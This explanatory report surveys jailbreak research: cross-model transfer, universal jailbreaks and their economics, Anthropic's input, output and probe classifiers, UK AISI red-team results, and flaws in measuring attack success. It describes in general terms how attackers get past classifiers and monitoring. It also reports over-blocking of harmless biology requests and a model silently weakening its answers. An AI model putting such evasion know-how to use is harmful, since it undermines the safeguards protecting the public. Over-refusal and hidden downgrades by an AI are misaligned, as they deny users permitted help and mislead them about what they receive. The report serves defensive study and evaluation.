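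Image attacks have done no better. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested an image meant to jailbreak any model that accepts images. GPT-5's answers were judged harmful for 26% of requests with the image and 24% without it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the image lowered the rate from 30% to 20%. The researchers developed the image on a model with only 7 billion parameters and suspect the difference in size limited its effect.

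Attacks that use ordinary language over several turns transfer between models much more often than suffixes do. According to *ICON* (2026), 95.9% of the prompts that had jailbroken Claude 4.5 also worked on GPT-4o, and 92.3% worked on Llama 4. The lowest transfer rate it highlights, from GPT-4o to Qwen-max, was 67.9%. *ContextualJailbreak* also reports high transfer rates from an open-weight model to closed frontier models. *ICON* counted only prompts that had already succeeded on one model, which favours strong attacks, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. But the gap is large, and it makes sense because a suffix depends on numerical details of the model used to find it, whereas a persuasive conversation exploits habits that every company trains into its chatbot, such as following the context and deferring to apparent authority.

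The evidence therefore supports a decline for only one family of jailbreak attacks. It is also weak evidence about the cause, because the studies used different questions, judges and models, and none followed one attack across several years of releases. Diverging defences probably contributed, as they seem to have for Bing Chat in 2023. In July 2026, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reported hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two companies' models and none for two other companies' models.

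### How universal the attacks are

Definitions of "universal" vary. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI security, requires success on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* specifies a method that works consistently "across many topics" but gives no percentage. A method that got answers to 60% of questions about chemical weapons would fail FAR.AI's test but would still be universal in the sense that it works on most of them.

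The number of attempts can change the result as much as the threshold. Angell and colleagues took ten replies to each prompt and judged success on the second model by the most harmful reply. With ten attempts, a jailbreak that works 30% of the time will almost always succeed at least once. Whether users call it universal may therefore depend on how many times they try each question.

Whether testers find universal jailbreaks also depends on how they search. FAR.AI used a deliberately basic set of attacks and found none for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. МирТесен's *Британский институт безопасности выявил серьёзные уязвимости в модели OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol*, a Russian repost of a news story, says that the UK's AI Security Institute did find some. This second-hand account is weak evidence, but it is compatible with FAR.AI's result because FAR.AI's attacks were basic.

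How long a jailbreak keeps working is the least studied part of its reach. Zou and colleagues told the companies about their attack before publishing it and expected the examples in the paper to stop working. Blocking specific examples is much easier than removing the weakness behind them. In June 2026, Willison was still wondering whether Anthropic had ever dealt with that class of attack. The Reddit method that Fire and colleagues tried still worked on many models months after it became public.

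### What universality does to cost

The average cost of a forbidden answer is roughly

D ÷ N + c

where D is the cost of discovering the jailbreak, N is the number of answers that everyone obtains with it before a fix, and c is the user's own cost for each answer. Suppose an expert spends $10,000 finding a universal jailbreak and posts it online, where 20 people a day use it for five questions each. If the company takes 200 days to fix it, they obtain 20,000 answers and the discovery costs 50 cents per answer. If the company takes two days, they obtain 200 answers at $50 each. With a narrow jailbreak, N stays small unless many people want the same answer.

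A cross-model jailbreak raises N further, because users can move to another company's chatbot when the first company fixes the flaw. Quick fixes also achieve less when D is low. FAR.AI put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5 at about $58, so an attacker can easily afford to find another after a fix.

If the finder reports the jailbreak privately and nobody else discovers it, N stays close to zero. Anthropic has offered up to $25,000 for verified universal jailbreaks, which gives finders a reason to report them privately. On Anthropic's severity scale, a publicly known technique gets the highest score for discoverability. A technique gets zero if it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

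The user's own cost, c, includes failed attempts and the risk of losing access. Deng and colleagues left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of their first experiment partly because its operator suspended accounts after repeated failures. A reliable universal jailbreak also lowers c, because someone who copies it makes fewer failed attempts and so is less likely to be caught.

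## What filters and monitoring around the model add

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can put safety classifiers around the model and monitor how customers use it, so an attacker has to get past more than the model's own refusals. The strongest of these systems have raised the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak from minutes to hours, and in some tests to tens of hours. They also block some harmless questions. By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had broken every system it had tested.

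### A guarded request, step by step

Suppose company A puts every safeguard it can around its film chatbot, and a user includes the word "marmalade" in a request for a film's ending. An input classifier scores the message before it reaches the chatbot. The classifier is a separate model with its own training, so "marmalade" probably has no effect on it, and it can block the message because the user is asking for an ending.

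If the user disguises the request well enough to pass, "marmalade" then stops the chatbot from refusing. An output classifier scores the reply while the chatbot is still writing it. Chatbots usually display replies as they write them, so a check at the end would either come too late or keep every user waiting. The classifier cuts the reply off once the score exceeds a set threshold, though the user may already have read the first few words.

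The company can also send a flagged request to a weaker model instead of blocking it, so that users with harmless questions still get an answer but attackers get less useful help.

Account monitoring covers many conversations. An attacker usually fails many times before finding a jailbreak that works, and those failures leave a record even if the last attempt gets past every filter. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists detecting and banning malicious users among the safeguards companies may use.

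If the input and output classifiers each missed one attack in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one in a hundred would pass both. But a well-disguised attack may get past both, so the real figure would be higher. These classifiers don't protect an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can run it without them.

### How Anthropic builds its classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described how Anthropic trains its input and output classifiers from a "constitution", a set of written rules for what to allow and block. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals but allow explanations of high-school chemistry. Without the list of permitted subjects, the classifiers block too many harmless requests.

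The researchers turn the rules into training examples using a language model that hasn't been trained to refuse. It writes questions in every permitted and forbidden category, then answers them. Software translates the examples into other languages, paraphrases them and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks, and contractors supply harmless questions. When Anthropic wants to cover a new danger, it can rewrite the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real ones.

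The input classifier is a language model that labels the user's whole message. Its training also teaches it to block attempts to set up a code that would make the reply unintelligible to the output classifier. The output classifier has a harder job because it has to judge a reply it has only partly seen. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. Its training minimises

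L = λ·L_next-token − Σₖ [y log pₖ + (1 − y) log(1 − pₖ)]

where y is 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and pₖ is the classifier's estimate after k tokens. L_next-token is the ordinary loss for predicting text, which the researchers keep to regularise the training, and λ sets how much it counts. If a reply is harmful, an estimate of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss and an estimate of 0.9 adds only 0.11, so the classifier learns to raise its estimate as early as the text justifies.

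Early in training, the classifier learns from its estimate at each token separately. Later, the researchers gradually replace this with the highest estimate so far, because the system can't undo a decision to stop. If the estimates for a reply run 0.02, 0.05, 0.91, 0.10 and the threshold is 0.8, the user never sees the fourth token. A lower threshold would stop more harmful replies but also more harmless ones.

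### Two rounds of attacks

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. About 183 people took an active part, and the researchers estimate that these participants spent more than 3,000 hours in total.

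None of the 113 reports the team received answered all ten questions, but nine answered more than six. Willison objected at the time that a partial jailbreak would also have shown worrying gaps. The researchers reply that many of the high-scoring answers were padded or only loosely related to the question. When they required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no participant answered more than six questions, even with all of that person's reports combined.

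The prototype had an unfair advantage because it was strict enough to refuse about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website. Through the programme, the team also found a software fault unrelated to the classifiers' accuracy. After the output classifier flagged a reply, the software sometimes let through up to 128 more tokens, which made one report look at first like a universal jailbreak.

The researchers then replayed a sample of the participants' prompts with different layers of defense switched on. The attack success rate was about 16% against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding an input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and also adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The 16% rate is surprisingly low for a model that doesn't refuse. The researchers think participants had often changed a question so much to get it past the filters that the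 answer no longer helped with the original one.

Anthropic also built a more practical version, limited to chemical weapons, and tested it with software-generated jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same research, 86% of 10,000 such prompts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. A version of the improved filter with rules for all four kinds of weapon had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%, so wider coverage would have blocked considerably more harmless requests. All these figures come from Anthropic itself.

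In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 chats. The filters held for five days. Four participants then got through all eight questions. One used what Anthropic judged a universal jailbreak, and another used a borderline case. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

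Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it could normally have investigated accounts that kept setting them off and fixed the weaknesses participants found. The challenge was harder in another respect, because a real attacker isn't limited to a week.

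Sharma and colleagues argue that even a filter that sometimes fails can prevent a complicated project, because the attacker needs a good answer at every step. Their most successful participant got answers to six of ten questions, which they treated as a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a project needed ten detailed answers, the chance of getting them all would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The researchers acknowledge that treating the steps as independent is a simplification. It favors the defender, because a jailbreak that works on one question is more likely to work on the next. If the attacker had a universal jailbreak, the chance would hardly fall as the number of steps grew.

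### A cheaper filter that reads internal activity

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported that the original design judged the user's message and the chatbot's reply separately, so it could miss a conversation in which neither looked harmful alone. Attacks that exploited this weakness also made the model less competent. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack, but only to 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues worry that attackers could find methods that reduce competence less.

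The remedy was an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the message that prompted it. It cost 50% more to run than the original pair of classifiers. To save money, a smaller classifier screened everything first and passed on only the suspicious cases, about a tenth of the traffic. The smaller classifier can be oversensitive because its false alarms lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

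The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, which reads the chatbot's own internal activity while it writes. Zhao and colleagues had used the same kind of signal for their harm detector. The probe computes

p = σ(w·a + b)

where a is the list of activations for a token, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The chatbot has already computed the activations, so the probe has very little to add. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

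A single odd token can produce a high score, so the researchers average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens during training. If one token scored 8 and the other fifteen scored −4, the average would be −3.25, comfortably on the harmless side. When the smoothed score is high enough, the system calls in a larger classifier and combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

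Combining the probe with the larger classifier works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. Two ordinary classifiers give more similar results, so adding the second helps less.

The table compares the four designs. A "serious flaw" is an attack that drew out at least half as much detail as an unguarded model gives, on more than five of eight questions about weapons.

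| Design | Running cost (original = 100) | Serious flaws found | Attack attempts | Ordinary traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the drop in extra compute. Anthropic says the final version adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% in 2025.

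The company also claims an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38% to 0.05%. This is less convincing because the first figure comes from the 2025 paper, which used a different set of rules and a small sample. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the original design for comparison, it flagged 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. Two of their intermediate versions flagged less than the final one. The 0.05% figure is the share of all traffic the system flagged during a month-long background trial, so it includes any requests that really were harmful.

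The evidence of better security is encouraging but limited. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final version and found one serious flaw, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. At the original design's rate, they would have expected between three and four flaws in that many attempts. If attempts were independent, they would still find one or none about 12% of the time at that rate. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks of the two-classifier version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

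### OpenAI's and Google's filters

OpenAI also uses two stages for biology. Cunningham and colleagues quote its description of the first as "a fast, topical classifier" that determines whether the content is about biology. A classifier that takes more compute then examines the content the first one flags. Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of harm or a jailbreak rather than for a particular subject.

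Each approach probably has a drawback. OpenAI's has to send many homework questions to the second stage, because most questions about biology are harmless. It should also catch unfamiliar jailbreaks well, as long as the conversation is still recognisably about biology. But if an attacker disguises the subject completely, the second stage may never see the conversation. The quoted description doesn't include either stage's error rate, so we can't tell from it which approach works better.

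Outsiders have learned about Google's filters partly by attacking them, as when Deng and colleagues inferred that Bard checked its own replies. In July 2026, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, where the search found none. Gemini's result could mean that Google had a weak classifier, one that didn't cover the tested subjects, or a threshold set high to avoid annoying users, and an attack on the whole system can't distinguish between these explanations.

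### When almost every alarm is false

Very few people ask a chatbot for help with a weapon, so most of the conversations that even an accurate filter flags are harmless. If 100 out of 10 million conversations are harmful, a classifier with a 95% catch rate flags 95 of those 100. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 10,000 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore only 0.94%, as low as that of the document filter in the earlier example. Raising the catch rate to 100% would barely change the precision. To make half the flags correct, the company would have to reduce the false-positive rate about a hundredfold.

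At Anthropic's 0.05% flag rate, 10 million conversations would produce 5,000 flags. If only 100 of those conversations were harmful, at least 4,900 of the flags would be mistakes, and the flag rate would be nearly the same as the false-positive rate. The real number of harmful conversations is unknown.

The company's response to a flag therefore matters a great deal. Blocking 10,000 replies out of 10 million would annoy users, and sending those users to a weaker model would annoy them less. Banning 10,000 people to stop 95 would be indefensible. Having employees read every flagged conversation first, at five minutes each, would take about 840 hours.

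As with training documents, a second classifier would remove most of the wrong flags if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. But both are likely to flag a harmless question about growing a virus for a vaccine.

Account monitoring has the same problem, though it is less obvious. Suppose the 10 million conversations come from a million accounts with ten each, all 100 harmful ones come from ten attackers, and the company investigates any account with at least three flags. It would almost certainly catch all ten attackers, and if false alarms fell at random, it would probably investigate no innocent people.

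However, some users trigger false alarms more often than others. If 100 of the accounts belonged to virologists, and the classifier flagged 30% of their harmless conversations, the company would investigate about 62 of them alongside the ten attackers. Counting flags screens out users who are flagged by chance, but not those whose legitimate work resembles an attacker's. A company can deal with this by verifying who those users are, which is one reason Anthropic now offers some biologists vetted access.

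### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that flag requests involving cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that users saw a notice when this happened. The company said this occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. Five per cent is a hundred times the flag rate of the filter on Sonnet 4.5, though a session can contain many requests and Fable's filters cover more subjects.

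Anthropic admitted at the launch that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that its writer was given a weaker model just for asking "What is protein?" Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that users also reported sessions stopping in the middle of harmless tasks, and the over-blocking became a running joke.

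When a request seemed aimed at building advanced language models, one restriction made Fable 5 give a weakened answer without notifying the user. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, the company dropped the secrecy within about a day of the announcement and began openly sending such requests to Opus 4.8. Hiding a downgrade adds some security, because attackers can't easily work around a filter if they don't know it has fired. But it also hides the filter's mistakes, so a researcher could publish a test of Fable 5 without knowing that its answers had been weakened.

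In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirmed that the company had knowingly blocked almost all biology at launch. Anthropic said the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the filter. Its assessments had found that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. The company also argued that harmless and dangerous biology are hard to separate, since making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

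Anthropic had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, this cut biology requests sent to a weaker model (by then Opus 5) by about 85%. Most questions about symptoms and laboratory results now get through. Virology, toxicology and molecular design are still off limits, so Anthropic says professional biologists can't yet use the model for research.

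Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally caught dangerous requests, but it doesn't give the catch rates before and after the change. Any filter can produce fewer false alarms by flagging less, so without those rates, outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% reduction came from more accurate classification and how much from a higher threshold for flagging.

Anthropic reported in September that the next version, Fable 5.1, had 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. It explained that this was partly because it now allows users to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write programs that exploit them. Some requests that used to be forbidden now count as harmless. The new rule may well be sensible, but changing which requests are allowed isn't the same as making the classifier more accurate.

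Anthropic is also trying to reconcile monitoring with its business customers' wish that it keep none of their data. It plans to store the records on cloud servers that the customer controls. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without Anthropic keeping any of their data, which presumably makes slow attacks harder to detect.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute has tested leading systems since 2023. In May 2024 it found four widely used chatbots highly vulnerable to simple attacks. When testers repeated the same attack five times, the chatbots gave harmful answers in 90% to 100% of cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*.

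By the end of 2025, the institute reported real progress in safeguards against the misuse of AI for biological weapons. It compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a jailbreak that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and a new method, about 40 times as much effort. The institute attributes the improvement to added layers of protection, such as Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's deliberative alignment, and to faster fixes for universal jailbreaks. It doesn't name the two systems, and comparing one pair can't establish a rate of improvement.

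The UK AI Security Institute found much less progress elsewhere. Some recent systems could still be broken with basic public jailbreaks, and a system with strong safeguards on biology was often much easier to break on other subjects. It would explain this gap if companies write their classifiers' rules mainly for the worst dangers. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. A capable chatbot can even be easier to attack if it can process a language that the weaker classifier guarding it can't.

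Every system the institute had tested by then could be jailbroken, and the jailbreaks drew out answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. In May 2026, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Claude and Gemini.

Cyber misuse looks particularly difficult to prevent. The institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. OpenAI also acknowledged, according to the security company Penligent, that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, some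 within hours. OpenAI said it had blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

The testers who needed six or seven hours were professionals working with the companies' cooperation, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. Still, that is only a working day for a specialist, which hardly seems enough to protect instructions for making weapons. The institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems can still lengthen the time between when a dangerous ability appears and when it becomes cheap and widely available.

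## How attack success is measured across vendors

Researchers usually measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of forbidden questions, or of attack attempts, that produced a harmful answer. The rate can depend as much on the test as on the model, so differences between published rates for two companies' models may come from the tests rather than the safeguards. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that the same attack on the same three models scored 96.0% with one judge and 2.7% with another.

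### What goes into the percentage

For n forbidden questions with up to K attempts at each, a common formula is

ASR = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 for at least one t ≤ K]

Here qᵢ is a question, yᵢₜ is the model's reply to it on attempt t, and J is the judge's verdict, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The bracketed term equals 1 if any attempt succeeded, so a question that took fifty attempts counts the same as one that took a single attempt.

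Other studies divide the number of successes by the number of attempts. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) does this and counts a success only if at least four of five judges ruled the reply harmful. Its strongest attack succeeded in 5.02% of attempts on Claude Fable 5 and 8.52% on Opus 4.8. Neither figure is comparable with a rate per question. If testers tried every question 20 times and succeeded exactly once with each, the success rate would be 5% per attempt but 100% per question.

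The choice of questions also affects the success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful questions from a large earlier comparison of jailbreaks. Depending on the model, the chatbot had answered between 31% and 52% of them without any jailbreak. Some asked for tips on using adult dating apps or how adult websites run paid subscriptions. No reasonable reading of the companies' policies would forbid answering these. Ten questions concerned political activities, which OpenAI restricts, but the researchers judged that answering only one of them would clearly violate its policy. The earlier comparison had counted answers in this category as successful attacks and reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

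Most attacks have several possible settings, and a study may report results for only one. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) compared the best single setting's success rate with the share of questions on which at least one setting succeeded. The second figure was 18 to 33 percentage points higher across two kinds of attack and three models, so reporting one setting understates how many questions a persistent attacker can get answered.

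Finally, testers may attack a bare model or a full product. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) of Cisco tested 15 commercial models without the content filters and standing instructions of a finished product. Changing just one setting, by switching on reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, cut the success rate of attacks over several turns from 88.30% to 43.47%.

### How more attempts raise the rate

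Suppose that the film chatbot from the earlier example has a 2% chance of revealing a film's ending each time someone asks, and that attempts are independent. A tester who asks once about each of a hundred films will get about two endings. If the tester asks a hundred times about each film, the expected share of endings revealed is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The ASR rises from 2% to 87% even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

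That calculation assumes every question has the same chance of success. If the chatbot always revealed the same two endings out of 100 and never the other 98, the rate would be 2% after one attempt and still 2% after a hundred. A rate for single attempts therefore can't show how much an attacker would gain by repeating them.

Chouldechova and colleagues varied the temperature of Llama 2, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures. But raising the temperature increased the success rate over 49 attempts, because the model gained a small chance of answering some questions it had almost always refused. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that with up to about 10,000 attempts per prompt, success did not follow the fixed power law that earlier work had described. A tester therefore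 can't safely predict the result of many thousands of attempts from a few hundred.

Unequal numbers of attempts can also make one attack look better than another. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a 2023 study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method on a Llama 2 model and 31% for Zou and colleagues' suffix search. The first figure was based on 392 replies per question and the second on one.

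The team also asked Llama 2 7B the 160 questions without a jailbreak, sampling 50 replies to each at a high temperature. The judge rated at least one reply as successful for 83% of the questions. In the earlier comparison, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on this model, and most had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, but the result suggests that some elaborate jailbreaks achieve little more than asking repeatedly.

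Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing how many replies each was allowed per question. On Vicuna 7B, an attack that rewords the request led one that uses a fictional story by 32 percentage points when the rewording attack was allowed up to 25 replies and the story only one. When both were allowed five, rewording trailed by 50 points. The researchers had also reduced the rewording attack's separate searches from five to one, which may explain part of the change.

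### How judges decide

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) explains that many early studies counted an attack as a success if the reply did not begin with a stock refusal. By that rule, the reply "The ending is very moving" from the film chatbot would have counted as a success.

HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two widely used test suites from 2024, measure whether the reply does what the attacker wanted. HarmBench covers 510 harmful behaviours, and its testers send one prompt and score one reply. Its developers trained a classifier from Llama 2 13B to judge whether the reply is an example of the behaviour, based on a written description of that behaviour. JailbreakBench uses a general-purpose language model, which applies a fixed set of written criteria and returns a single verdict.

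Both suites give a yes-or-no result, which doesn't show how useful an answer is. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that existing evaluation methods significantly overstated how well jailbreaks worked, compared with human judgments. Many attacks with reported success rates near 100% were getting replies that did not refuse but contained little useful information. Their own judge, StrongREJECT, scores a reply as

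score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) ÷ 8

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c rate how specific and convincing the answer is, from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0. So does a reply that avoids refusing but is as vague and unconvincing as possible. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores 0.875.

But a convincing answer may be false, like the medical answers that Rathi and Radford's filtered models gave.

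Mu compared six automated judges on two sets of replies that people had already labelled. On the first set, 400 replies that included refusals, StrongREJECT agreed with the human labels 89.5% of the time and HarmBench 88.3%. A newer judge called JADES, which breaks each forbidden question into smaller ones and scores them separately, agreed 92.3% of the time. JADES also did best on the second set, which is better evidence because its developers created the first. To make the comparison fairer, Mu ran every judge except HarmBench's on the same underlying language model, so the scores may differ from those of the released versions.

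The second set contained 330 replies that were not refusals, of which people had labelled 73 as successes. JailbreakBench's judge agreed with 85.5% of the labels, but calling every reply a failure would have matched 78%. Mu's other figures imply that the judge must have counted about 85 successes, 30 of them wrongly, and missed about 18 real ones. The resulting ASR would be 26%, close to the true 22%, because the mistakes partly cancelled out. A judge can therefore produce a nearly correct ASR even when about a third of the successes it reports are wrong.

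Human labels aren't perfectly reliable. Two people labelling jailbreak attempts for FAR.AI's security leaderboard had a Cohen's κ of 0.80, where 1 means they always agree and 0 means they agree only as often as chance would predict.

### How judges' mistakes distort the rate

The 96.0% and 2.7% rates came from an attack that translates forbidden requests into languages with relatively little text online. A judge that checked only for refusal phrases gave the higher rate, and a language model following StrongREJECT's criteria gave the lower one. Nguyen and colleagues found that 31 of 50 final replies from one of the three models only translated the request back into English, without refusing or answering it.

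Neither type of judge is always stricter. A third judge, a classifier that earlier researchers had trained on human preferences, rated none of the fictional-story attack cases as successful, while the StrongREJECT-style judge rated 37.3% of them as successful. For the translation attack, the classifier's success rate was 62.7%, far higher than the StrongREJECT-style judge's. Applying a standard correction to every published rate would therefore not make the rates comparable.

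If a judge catches a share T of real successes and wrongly flags a share F of failures, it will on average report

measured ASR = T × (true ASR) + F × (1 − true ASR)

Chouldechova and colleagues compare two systems that both have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50%, using a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. On the first system, the judge labels 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones as successes, so the measured ASR is 60%. On the second, it labels 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes, so the measured ASR is 46%. The second system looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on its replies. The same can happen when two jailbreaks produce different styles of answer.

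FAR.AI published enough information about its judge to estimate its error rates. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) used three automated scores, which measured how fully a reply complied, how relevant it was, and how much of an expected list of harmful content it contained. A reply had to pass all three to count as a success. On 600 attempts, the judge agreed with the final human labels 89.0% of the time. It wrongly flagged only 2.3% of failures but missed 23.6% of successes.

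When real successes are rare, most of the successes such a judge reports are false positives. If the true ASR were 1%, the judge would report about 3%. A difference between two well-defended models with rates of 2% and 3% may therefore be due more to the judge's errors than to the models.

The judge's misses matter more for strong jailbreaks, because they can push a score below the 75% that FAR.AI requires to call a jailbreak universal. In biology the judge missed 33% of successes. If it did so for every jailbreak, one that always worked would score about 67%. The judge probably misses fewer clear, complete answers, since the team found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. But the count of universal jailbreaks in biology may still be too low.

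### Whether a jailbroken answer is any good

Souly and colleagues noticed that jailbreaks tend to make models less capable as well as less likely to refuse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss of accuracy. It would be hard to score real bomb instructions for accuracy, so they trained models to refuse harmless subjects, such as mathematics, in which every question has a known answer. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. In relative terms, the tax is

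tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ normal accuracy

"The Jailbreak Tax: How Useful Are Your Jailbreak Outputs?" measures the share of a model's normal accuracy that is lost when it is jailbroken. A model that normally gets 80% of questions right but only 60% when jailbroken has a jailbreak tax of 25%. The paper reports tests of eight jailbreaks on five sets of questions, in which accuracy consistently fell. All the jailbreaks tested on models trained to refuse mathematics got past the refusals, but accuracy dropped by as much as 92%.

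A jailbreak does little harm if it ruins the model's answers, but this loss of performance, called the jailbreak tax, seems to shrink as models improve. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. On average, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal score, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. Most of the jailbreaks disguised the text with a code, and the more capable models had less trouble understanding the questions because they could read codes that the weaker ones couldn't.

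The loss was larger on questions that required more reasoning. Across all the models, it averaged 21.8% on a set of difficult science questions and 12.0% on the biology section of WMDP, which mainly tests recall. In a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training had to carry out a task, the average loss was 40%. The loss may therefore be small for an attacker who needs facts, but it could still be large for one who needs the model to complete a long task.

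Zhu and colleagues also tested an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. It lowered Opus 4.6's score by only about 2%, and it got past Anthropic's classifiers on 92–100% of 25 harmful biology requests, depending on the model. They recommend that developers stop relying on jailbreaks to make answers worse. The scored questions were multiple-choice and only a proxy for dangerous biology, so the experiment shows that the model stayed competent but didn't test whether it would give a usable answer to a dangerous request.

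### Results across companies

MLCommons, a consortium that runs industry benchmarks, measures each system with and without attacks. Its AILuminate jailbreak benchmark first scores replies to ordinary harmful prompts, then applies a standard set of attacks that includes role play, misdirection and encoding, according to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*. The same evaluators score both rounds. The main result is the resilience gap:

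resilience gap = share of safe replies without attacks − share of safe replies under attack

MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* tested 39 models, and all of them did worse under attack than without it. It withholds the models' names, so nobody can use it to choose between vendors. A small drop in a model's share of safe replies can also be misleading. A model that fell from 60% to 55% would lose only 5 points and one that fell from 99% to 85% would lose 14, but the second is much safer both with and without an attack.

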